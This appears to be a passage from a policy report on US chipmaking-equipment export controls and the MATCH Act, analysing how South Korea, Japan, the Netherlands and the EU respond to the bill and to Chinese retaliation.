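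One reply to the charge of free-riding is that South Korean companies have more to lose in China than most. ASML expects to earn about a fifth of its revenue there in 2026, but it can sell a machine to another customer if a Chinese buyer drops out. Samsung cannot move the Chinese fab that makes 40 per cent of its NAND. The Global Times accused Washington of leaving South Korea "to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost". Lee notes that Beijing has an interest in driving Washington and Seoul apart, but still finds grounds for concern in the record.

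This cost has so far been smaller than the production figures suggest. All three fabs kept operating through each change of rules, and SK Hynix's earnings reached a record while its Chinese plants were on yearly licences. The share of output made in China measures the companies' exposure rather than their losses, since chips from Wuxi and Xi'an are sold worldwide. The South Korean companies have lost HBM sales, some upgrades and perhaps part of their Chinese market. They face a much larger loss later if the fabs fall too far behind to be worth running. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, expected in 2025 that the firms would keep the plants going mainly to maintain a presence in China and would focus on manufacturing at home.

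The charge of free-riding fits Samsung and SK Hynix poorly if it means taking sales that others have refused, because American law already limits their HBM, their foundry chips and their Chinese fabs, whether or not Seoul agrees. It better describes their interest in the MATCH Act. Under the earlier test, a free-rider should accept a ban that binds everyone. The two companies would benefit from a ban that stopped ASML and Tokyo Electron from supplying CXMT and YMTC but let them keep supplying the Korean-owned fabs in Xi'an and Wuxi. A ban without that exemption could close fabs that make two-fifths of the companies' main products. Their acceptance of a ban would depend largely on whether the exemption covers repairs, which the reports of 3 December do not settle.

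## Japan: dependence on Chinese sales and Chinese retaliation

Japan makes many of the tools that South Korean fabs buy, and Chinese customers matter more to its largest toolmaker than to ASML. The MATCH Act's House sponsor calculates that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second-largest and the United States' third-largest. Hamamoto (2026), who works for TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells export-control software, repeats these rankings in *What Is the MATCH Act?*. Japan is also close to China and relies on the United States for its defence, so it has a lot to lose by offending either country.

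### Sales to China

Chinese customers already accounted for 33 per cent of Japanese toolmakers' overseas sales in the 2021 financial year, according to a reporter's question in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). Japan's 2023 rules did not reduce this dependence at first, because Chinese fabs ordered more of the older tools that the rules did not cover. Fortune (2023) reported that the controls were hurting Tokyo Electron less than expected. The table combines Fortune's figures with later Nikkei Asia figures cited in Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*.

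| Quarter | China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales |
|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 24% |
| July–September 2023 | 43% |
| April–June 2024 | 50% |
| January–March 2025 | 34% |
| January–March 2026 | 27% |

Japan's five biggest chip equipment makers, including Tokyo Electron and Screen, sold ¥1.47 trillion ($9.2 billion) of equipment in China in the year to March 2026. Their sales there fell for the first time, by at least a tenth from the year before. Nikkei attributed the fall to Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers. TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Reportedly Sees China Sales Dropping to 30% in 2025* (2025) linked Tokyo Electron's expected decline to American tariffs and export controls. The end of Chinese stockpiling probably contributed too, because China's share of ASML's sales also fell after 2024, and ASML has almost no Chinese competition.

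Tokyo Electron has coped well with the fall. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which the company commissioned, gives record revenue of ¥2.44 trillion for the same year, with 34.1 per cent, or about ¥830 billion ($5.2 billion), from China. The company expected revenue in the next six months to be a third higher than a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Its Chinese share is still well above the fifth of revenue that ASML expects from China in 2026.

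Nikon and Canon both make lithography machines, but only Nikon and ASML make the immersion machines that the MATCH Act's sponsors most want to stop. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the bill, says that SMIC uses Nikon's NSR-S631E as well as ASML's machines to make 7-nanometre chips. In its *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026), Nikon told investors that it expected its dry and immersion machines to be the main source of growth in its chip business, and it mentioned China only in an answer about tariffs.

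### Warnings from Beijing and further Japanese controls

Chinese officials began warning Japan within days after it first announced export controls in March 2023. Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, told his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once used bullying to hold back Japan's own chip industry. He said Japan "should not help a villain do evil", according to a Chinese summary that CSIS quotes. Later that year China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. The online magazine Domino Theory treats this as a response to the American, Dutch and Japanese controls together.

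The pressure grew in 2024, when the United States was asking Japan for tighter export controls. That September, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had privately threatened "severe" economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Restricting mineral exports was an obvious way to retaliate, since China refined 85 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2021. The United States was also considering its own controls on Tokyo Electron's exports, so the Japanese government could expect a penalty whether or not it tightened its controls.

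Japan went ahead with more controls in 2024, on quantum technology and an advanced transistor design, and Domino Theory saw no significant public reaction from Beijing. In April 2025 Japan announced controls on more than a dozen further chip-related items. Hamamoto reports that an amendment to Japan's control list, apparently the same measure, took effect on 28 May and included advanced chipmaking tools. China's commerce ministry objected that the controls would disrupt business between the two countries. This objection was far milder than the retaliation Beijing had threatened, but Japan may also have done less than Washington wanted. By early October 2026 Japan had made no additions to its list that year aimed at chipmaking equipment.

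Japan's industry ministry, METI, tightened controls on machine tools from 16 August 2026, requiring case-by-case licences for the most precise five-axis machines, according to SMM's *Japan officially implements new export control regulations on high-end machine tools* (2026), a report from a Chinese metals-market service. The rule also covers important parts such as rotary tables and motorised spindles, as well as installation, upgrades, repairs and remote support. Exporters can complete orders signed before that date until the end of 2026. The new controls do not cover simpler three-axis and basic five-axis machines.

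SMM says that approval takes 45 to 180 days and that METI often rejects applications for aerospace and chipmaking uses. But it published this three weeks after the rule took effect, which is too early to judge from rejections how METI is applying it. Toshiba Machine sold broadly similar machines to the Soviet Union in the 1980s. This time Japan also requires licences for repairs and remote support, as the MATCH Act would for chipmaking tools.

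### Beijing's measures after the Taiwan remarks

On 7 November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Under Japanese security law, such a situation would allow the government to mobilise the armed forces (Taipei Times, 2026). China demanded that she retract the statement, and she refused.

On 6 January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges China to Revoke Dual-Use Goods Export Ban* (2026), Japan protested the same day that the ban singled it out, and feared that it would cover rare earths and semiconductors. LatestLY's *China Squeezes Japan on Dual-use Exports Amid Taiwan Spat* describes the restrictions as applying to goods for Japan's military. The difference matters to Japanese manufacturers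 because a ban on military buyers would not affect most of them unless Chinese officials interpreted it broadly.

The next day China opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films on wafers. Chinese producers had complained that the price of imports from Japan had fallen by 31 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Tokyo Electron's shares fell 4 per cent on 8 January, although the company sells machines and the investigation concerned a chemical.

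China added Japanese organisations to its export control and watch lists on 24 February. In June it added 40 Japanese entities, 20 to each list (Hsiao 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*).

On 8 September Chinese customs began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 per cent of the value of imported Japanese dichlorosilane gas. The deposits apply to exporters including Shin-Etsu Chemical and Denal Silane and are provisional until China finishes its investigation, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026), an Associated Press story. Japan is the leading producer of the very pure dichlorosilane that chipmaking requires, so the deposits also make production more expensive for Chinese fabs that cannot switch supplier.

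### Taiwan or chips?

The dual-use ban is the clearest case of retaliation for Takaichi's remarks. It came two months after them, while China was still demanding a retraction, and more than seven months after Japan's last controls on chipmaking tools took effect. Press reports from January and September link it to Taiwan.

The listings of Japanese organisations are also hard to attribute to chip controls. He Yongqian, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said the February listings were meant to curb Japan's "remilitarisation" and nuclear ambitions, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. For the June listings, Beijing cited national security and the need for closer oversight of dual-use exports. The June measures came within two weeks of Japan's announcement of its machine-tool controls on 16 June and may have been a response to them, but the timing is the only evidence for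 this.

The motive for the dichlorosilane deposits is the least certain. Officially they are a response to cheap imports, and China has a commercial interest in protecting its own producers. Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* says they are "apparently" part of the campaign that followed the Taiwan remarks. The Austrian financial news report *Aktien von Advantest, Renesas und Softbank sacken ab* (finanzen.at, 2026) says Beijing also regards Japan's security ties with Washington and its part in Western chip controls as provocations, and that many observers see the measures as a response to both. China opened the case the day after the dual-use ban, which makes a purely commercial motive unlikely. Its choice of a chipmaking chemical could reflect a grievance over chip controls, or anger about Taiwan and a wish to hurt a valuable Japanese industry.

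Before 2026, Japanese officials had to guess whether Beijing would carry out its private threats. Now they know that it will restrict goods Japanese factories need, at least over Taiwan. Beijing could still go further. In January, state-aligned media said the government was considering additional limits on rare earths.

### Tokyo and the MATCH Act

Dutch ministers have lobbied openly against the MATCH Act, and five other EU governments backed them at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November 2026. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) and 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) describe this opposition in detail but mention no objection from the Japanese government. But 葉, a Taiwanese journalist, lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon among the companies under pressure from the bill.

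The toolmakers have also said little. Mark Dougherty of Tokyo Electron's American unit welcomed closer coordination between Washington and Tokyo in 2025, before the bill existed. The company held an earnings briefing on 30 April 2026, eight days after the House committee approved the bill. Envalith's account of the briefing lists tighter export controls as a risk but includes no company view on the bill.

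The bill's cost to Japan depends on its final list of tools. Tokyo Electron makes a full range of cryogenic etching tools, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but the committee version no longer lists them. If the countrywide ban covers only immersion lithography, Nikon would be the Japanese company hurt most. If it covers all of category 3B001, as the committee's text provides, Tokyo Electron would lose far more.

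Losing servicing revenue from China would be a second large cost. Tokyo Electron earned ¥626 billion from parts, upgrades and maintenance in the year to March 2026, about a quarter of its total revenue. If China's share of that was the same as its share of the company's other revenue, servicing there brought in about 9 per cent of the total. ChinaTalk's estimate of up to 25 per cent for allied companies is therefore much too high for Tokyo Electron, as it is for ASML.

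### Why Tokyo is quieter than The Hague

One explanation is that China threatens Japan more directly than it threatens the Netherlands. A government that fears a war over Taiwan is easier to persuade that a Chinese fab might serve the Chinese military. Akira Amari, a former economy minister from the ruling party, told the Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, that Takaichi's remarks were not a mistake and that the party's position on Taiwan would not change. Japan began requiring licences to export the older class of immersion machines in July 2023, fourteen months before the Netherlands did.

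The same threat has also made Japanese officials cautious. In February 2023 Amari questioned "whether we must match that exactly", referring to the strict American rules, according to TechHQ's *Will Japan impose a milder restriction on chip gear exports*. Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* reported that some officials in Tokyo worried that a combative American approach would needlessly provoke Beijing. Tokyo Electron also kept selling to Chinese companies on American lists. The threat is a better explanation for Japan's acceptance of controls on advanced tools than for its silence about a bill that would impose them from Washington.

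Japan's dependence on the United States is a stronger explanation for that silence, although the Netherlands also relies on American protection through NATO. The Dutch can ask other EU governments to share the risk of a quarrel with Washington, and several have done so. Japan has no comparable group. It also promised the United States $550 billion of investment and loans in return for lower tariffs. In October 2026 Ryosei Akazawa, the minister whose department runs Japan's export controls, praised a chip plant in New York State that Japanese public lenders will help finance, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. Chip Project Significant for Japan-U.S. AI Edge*. A public attack on the MATCH Act could put that arrangement at risk.

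Tokyo expected stronger American backing against Chinese retaliation, but analysts say Washington held back, according to The Star's *China’s pressure campaign tests Trump’s commitment to Japan* (2026). Disappointment might have made Japan more critical of the United States, but it could equally have made Tokyo more careful, because a government unsure of its protector has more reason to avoid annoying that protector.

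The remaining explanation, that Japanese officials dislike criticising others in public, is weak as a general claim. Minoru Kihara, the government's chief spokesman, called China's dual-use restrictions "absolutely unacceptable", and in the 1980s Tokyo openly asked President Reagan to veto sanctions on Toshiba. There is better evidence for a narrower version, that Japan now keeps its disagreements with Washington private. According to Verdict, a business technology magazine, an anonymous industry ministry official spoke in 2023 of "an odd discomfort" with the American rules and said that a government did not need to name a country when it could simply control the item.

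Officials who think this way may be arguing with Washington in private, so the lack of public protest is poor evidence that Japan accepts the bill. A public protest would also carry a particular risk for Tokyo in 2026. China's foreign ministry attacked the MATCH Act in May, as President Trump arrived in Beijing, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. If Japan joined the criticism while under Chinese sanctions, Beijing could claim that its pressure was working.

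Like the Netherlands, Japan could comply quietly by refusing licences for the tools it already controls, though it would probably need new powers to restrict servicing. Japanese toolmakers would still lose the sales, and Chinese customers would soon notice the refusals.

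## The Netherlands, Germany and the European Union

The Dutch government has fought the MATCH Act in public, while the Japanese government has kept quiet about it. Dutch ministers accept that ASML should not sell China everything it can make, and the government has kept the company's best machines out of China since 2019. But the ministers want to decide for themselves what ASML may sell there.

### Who decides in Europe

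The European Union keeps a common list of goods that need an export licence, but each member state issues the licences and enforces the rules for its own exporters. As Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter note in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the EU has no counterpart to BIS. Brussels sets trade policy, so the EU can raise tariffs on American goods, but the European Commission cannot approve or refuse the sale of an ASML machine. According to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian summary of a Politico report, this division of powers hindered Dutch efforts to bring other member states round to a similar position after the 2023 understanding with Washington.

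The Netherlands controlled goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement's list on its own in 2023 and 2024, and again from 1 April 2025, when it began requiring licences for some measuring and inspection equipment. These controls contradict another claim by Benson and Linafelter, that the Netherlands and Japan cannot take such measures. The 2025 measure was small, but it affected a business in which ASML competes with the American firm KLA, which already needed American licences to supply advanced Chinese fabs.

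Germany matters mainly as a supplier. Zeiss can send its optics to ASML without an export licence because they stay inside the EU, and the Dutch then decide where the finished machine may go. Berlin decides what German firms may ship directly to China, such as spare parts. The MATCH Act counts parts as equipment, so Germany would probably have to adopt controls of its own. Trumpf, the other large German supplier, makes lasers for EUV machines, which ASML cannot sell to China anyway. But it also makes generators for etching and deposition tools, and the House committee's text lists generators among the parts that officials must consider. Trumpf could therefore lose Chinese business even if ASML lost none.

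### Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025, China retaliated quickly against the Netherlands in a dispute that did not involve chipmaking tools. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that the Chinese firm Wingtech bought in 2019, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of the company, citing "serious governance shortcomings". According to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*, Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, who ran Nexperia, had a conflict of interest and had tried to dismiss three board members who were not Chinese. The government said this put crucial technological knowledge on European soil at risk.

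American export controls also played a part. Wingtech was on the Entity List, and that September BIS issued a rule extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. CSIS thinks American pressure over this rule, which Washington later delayed, contributed to the Dutch decision. The two explanations are compatible, since a government worried about Zhang's management would have worried more if his ownership was about to cut the company off from American supplies.

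China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips. The shortage disrupted supply chains as far away as Mexico, where Honda plants shut down. The Dutch government suspended its intervention in November 2025, but a Dutch court's measures remain in force, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). Those measures removed the Chinese managers and took away most of Wingtech's voting rights, so Cybernews's description of the suspension as returning control to China is misleading.

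A year later, Wingtech and Nexperia are fighting in Dutch and Chinese courts. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) from Nexperia companies and managers in China, where a court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan in August 2026. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in proceedings in Amsterdam and accuses Wingtech of building a rival supply chain in China. On 2 November a court in Dongguan barred several Nexperia managers and companies from selling shares, assets or intellectual property. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or pay penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

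The officials the Dutch court appointed to oversee Nexperia are looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed that Wingtech keep only the Chinese operations (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

The first two months of the affair matter most for chipmaking tools. Beijing put the Dutch government under heavy pressure by withholding some of the cheapest chips on the market. The Dutch government suspended its decision after talks with Beijing, so diplomacy may have mattered as well as the shortage. Either way, China retaliated against a decision The Hague had made under its own law, so keeping export decisions in Dutch hands would not spare the Netherlands such retaliation and might invite it.

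### The missing machine

In June 2026 Washington's accusations against ASML went beyond sales of older machines. According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives in several meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any part specially designed for one. It added that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes, are the size of a school bus and need constant servicing, so nobody could move and run one without its knowledge.

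American officials have published no evidence that ASML exported EUV-related equipment. Officials who anonymously accused the company of doing so said their information was too sensitive to share, and the Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, so it does not rule out a resale by someone else. But its practical argument makes it very unlikely that a complete, working machine reached China, because the customer would notice the loss and ASML would notice a request to service the machine in the wrong country. Components are easier to smuggle, so the anonymous complaint about EUV-related equipment is more plausible, though no better supported by public evidence. American officials may also have seen signs of the prototype EUV machine that China has reportedly built.

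In 2019, American officials gave Mark Rutte a classified report when they wanted the Dutch to stop an EUV sale. If they have comparable evidence now, they could show it to the Dutch government without publishing it. Until they persuade someone outside Washington, the allegation is a poor reason to tighten Dutch controls.

### The campaign against the MATCH Act

That month the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Lutnick in Washington to argue against the bill, according to 24matins' *L'Europe conteste le nouveau tour de vis américain sur les puces* (2026). It was the second round of such visits by Dutch ministers since April. "Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction," Sjoerdsma said afterwards, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He said the matter was "for us to decide" because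 it concerned the core of the Dutch economy. ASML had earned €27 billion in China over three years.

In September the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said he had discussed the bill with President Trump and was "pretty confident" of a workable agreement (Mint, *Dutch Premier Hopes to Prevent More US Export Curbs on ASML*, 2026). Other European governments also hoped for months that Trump's pragmatic approach to chip exports would stop the bill. An industry representative told Politico that the Europeans had reacted late. Jetten blamed the Nvidia scandal for the change of mood in Congress.

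In the last week of November the Dutch approached Beijing, Washington and Brussels at almost the same time. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi. Their joint text, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026), "reaffirmed the importance of the bilateral export control consultations". The wording implies that the consultations already existed, and the text contains no commitment on licences. The Hague can use the declaration to explain its decisions to Beijing, which can cite it if the Dutch tighten their rules without warning.

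The next day Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be told what to do". He said he was working with Germany, France and the Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures, according to a Global Times article citing Reuters (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). On 27 November Jetten announced that he would raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December (Arab News, *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*). His cabinet also wanted Congress to separate the bill from the defence budget, because it saw no chance of Congress rejecting that budget (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*).

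EU trade ministers discussed the matter in Brussels on 30 November. Sjoerdsma said that colleagues agreed on the importance of a joint European response but saw no need to say yet what it would be, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. France and Ireland backed the Dutch, though the French minister, Nicolas Forissier, did not want to rush to take a position while Congress was still considering the bill. Michał Baranowski of Poland asked both sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other (UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*).

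The Commission's caution has much to do with tariffs. In the deal the Commission struck with Trump at Turnberry, Scotland, in 2025, the United States promised to cap tariffs on European goods at 15 per cent. But about €22 billion of European exports still face higher rates, and a week before the meeting Washington announced new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, over industrial overcapacity (ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026)). Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, complained publicly about the MATCH Act but privately asked ministers to handle it discreetly, one person told Politico. A quarrel over ASML could cost exporters in all 27 member states, most of which sell no chipmaking tools.

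American officials told the Europeans that the bill came from Congress and that the White House had not wanted it. The bill did originate in Congress, but the White House could have tried to have it removed from the defence bill. Eastland notes that administrations usually lobby for changes while Congress reconciles the two versions of the defence bill, and that in 2025 the White House supported Nvidia's successful effort to remove a chip bill at that stage. The MATCH Act came through the same stage almost unchanged. Its Senate sponsor, Pete Ricketts, told Politico that he would not alter it to protect European industry.

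Jetten may therefore meet Trump after Congress has settled the text, and perhaps after it has voted. Trump could hardly veto the whole defence bill for ASML's sake, but the act would leave his officials some discretion. A Dutch request not to enforce the law is best read as a request to use that discretion generously. In return, the Americans would probably want the Dutch to refuse more licences.

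ASML could lose substantial revenue, although published estimates measure different things. JPMorgan expects the proposed controls to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) quotes ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, as estimating that a full servicing ban would cost 14 to 15 per cent of revenue. That figure almost certainly includes lost machine sales, because the usual estimate of ASML's service income in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or 2 to 3 per cent of its expected revenue for 2026.

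### Sovereignty

The Dutch argue that Washington has no right to decide what leaves the Netherlands. The law on this is unsettled, since the Dutch court that rejected an American embargo in 1982 did not consider claims based on American parts or technology. The Dutch argument is weakest where the United States withholds its own components and strongest for servicing, where the bill might require a Dutch engineer to get American permission to repair a Dutch machine in China.

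An American critic could argue that the Dutch invoke sovereignty to protect ASML's sales. The Dutch record partly supports this view, because the government has usually tightened its rules after American pressure. In that sense, the Dutch have defended the formal independence of their decisions more than the content, as Sweden did in 1951.

But Dutch control over licences also affects what China receives. The Hague apparently licensed dozens of NXT:1980i machines for Chinese fabs in 2025, and American officials would probably have refused many of those licences. The Dutch and the Americans disagree about which sales are dangerous as well as who should decide, so a purely formal concession like the one Sweden received would not settle the dispute.

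Most of the machines that worry Congress reached China legally, with a Dutch licence or before the Dutch required one. Šefčovič's claim that European controls work and have had "no leakage" therefore does not address the disagreement, which is over whether the rules should allow such sales.

Jetten also argues, as critics often do, that tighter limits would "only spur innovation in China". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026)).

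### AI chips and the double standard

Sjoerdsma told parliament that the United States still lets American firms sell some advanced AI chips to China while asking its allies for stricter controls. "That doesn't add up," he said. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. These sales, and especially the government's share of the proceeds, are hard to reconcile with lithography controls if the purpose of those controls is to deny China computing power.

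Defenders of the American position answer that the double standard among toolmakers favors the allies, since Lam and Applied Materials face tighter rules than ASML or Tokyo Electron. They also argue that selling chips while withholding tools can be a coherent policy, because a Chinese company that buys Nvidia's processors remains dependent on American supply, while one that buys lithography machines can learn to do without it. The second argument works only if the aim is to keep China dependent. It does not fit the military argument that BIS has made since 2022, because an H200 bought from Nvidia can still run weapons simulations.

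Congress may soon weaken the European complaint. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban Blackwell-class chips, and the third bill in the defence package would require location tracking or a similar safeguard for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia says it has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, but the reported ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, and a later administration could license it again.

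If Congress passes all three bills, American firms will be closer to sharing the restrictions than at any time since the dispute began. The Dutch response would then show how much the double standard matters to them. Dutch criticism of the double standard is fair, but removing it would probably not win Dutch consent, because ministers also call the bill disproportionate and reject any American rule over Dutch exports.

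### Russia as the nearer threat

European governments care less than Washington about denying chips to China partly because they see Russia as the main danger to Europe. That view is a weak argument against the MATCH Act. A Chinese military fab can still do harm while Russia is at war, and Chinese firms have supplied Russia with goods it uses to make weapons, for which the EU has sanctioned some of them.

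The Russian threat also gives European governments a reason to accept American demands, because they rely on the United States for weapons and intelligence. CSIS thinks they could fear losing both if they defied American export controls. It also mentions the president's repeated threats to invade a NATO ally, which make closer cooperation with Washington harder to defend to European voters. In their arguments, Dutch ministers have relied much more on sovereignty and ASML's importance. In his September interview, Jetten discussed the MATCH Act and sanctions on Russia separately, without using one to argue about the other.

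### What the Blocking Statute could do

If the bill becomes law, the EU could forbid European companies to obey it by adding it to the annex of the Blocking Statute. The EU adopted the statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. European companies may not comply with a law listed in the annex, whether by acting or by refusing to act, and must tell the Commission if a listed law affects their interests. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on a listed law, and companies can sue to recover losses it causes them. National governments set the penalties for breaking the statute. The Commission can let a company comply if disobeying the foreign law would seriously damage the company or the EU.

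The EU blocking statute would cover the MATCH Act only if the Act were added to the statute's annex. The Commission could add it unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. If the Dutch then licensed an immersion machine for a Chinese fab and BIS refused permission, ASML could not lawfully cancel the order because of the American refusal. If it shipped the machine, it could lose access to American parts, including the light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in California. If it did not ship, the customer could sue it in a Dutch court.

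The customer might still lose. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. If the evidence suggests that the company was obeying a listed law, it must prove that it had another motive. National courts must also consider whether forcing it to continue would cause it disproportionate losses, and ASML could point to very large ones.

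Past cases suggest that European firms fear Washington more than they fear the EU's blocking statute. The EU added the renewed American sanctions on Iran to the statute's annex in August 2018, and the French oil company Total left its Iranian gas project the same month. European firms did defy Reagan over the Siberian pipeline in 1982, but they could make much of the equipment without American help, which ASML cannot do. The statute would be most useful as a threat that makes Washington reconsider before any company has to choose between American and European law.

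The EU could make other threats. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, allows tariffs and limits on public contracts in response to economic pressure on a member state, once a qualified majority of governments agrees that the pressure is coercion. The Commission is also preparing a new instrument to restrict access to the single market (TASR's *Šefčovič*). Jetten points out that both the Americans and the Chinese depend on ASML, and its former chief executive, Peter Wennink, thinks Europe should use that position more firmly. Withholding EUV machines from American fabs would be the most powerful threat, but it would hurt ASML's best customers, and the United States could retaliate by withholding parts.

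### Chinese penalties for obeying Washington

China now has a stricter version of the same idea. *Caught In The Crossfire*, a briefing by the law firm Jones Day on Mondaq, explains two decrees that China's State Council issued on 7 April 2026. Decree 835 lets the Ministry of Justice declare a foreign measure to be improper extraterritorial jurisdiction and order everyone in China not to comply. China can put companies that help carry out the measure on a Malicious Entity List, which exposes them and firms they control to asset freezes, fines, and bans on trade or investment. Chinese companies that suffer losses can sue for damages, and some violations may be crimes. Decree 834 allows investigations and countermeasures against foreign firms that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies.

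If BIS refused ASML a licence under the MATCH Act to service machines at SMIC, ASML would withdraw its engineers. The ministry could then declare the American rule improper and order ASML's Chinese subsidiary to ignore it, and SMIC could sue for the cost of its idle machines. ASML would face Chinese penalties if it followed the American rule, but ignoring that rule would put its American supplies at risk. Unlike the European statute, the Chinese system threatens assets and staff already within Beijing's reach.

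Beijing has begun to use these powers against the European Union as well as the United States. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that in May the ministry applied the new rules to an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In August it applied them to an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com's takeover of a German company. Under older rules, China had also forbidden compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese companies. Its commerce ministry has promised "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act passes.

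China would still have reason to spare ASML the harshest penalties. A trade ban on the company would cut Chinese fabs off from machines and repairs, which is what the MATCH Act's sponsors want. Fines, lawsuits, limits on raw materials or restrictions on other Dutch companies would harm China less. The decrees also leave important terms undefined, so Beijing can decide case by case how far to go.

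The decrees make it harder for the Dutch to choose between adopting the controls themselves and leaving them to Washington. If the Dutch government refused the licences under its own law, ASML would be obeying a Dutch rule on Dutch exports, which is difficult to call extraterritorial. That would protect the company better than an American order, although Decree 834 could still apply. But Beijing would then hold the Dutch government responsible, as it did over Nexperia.
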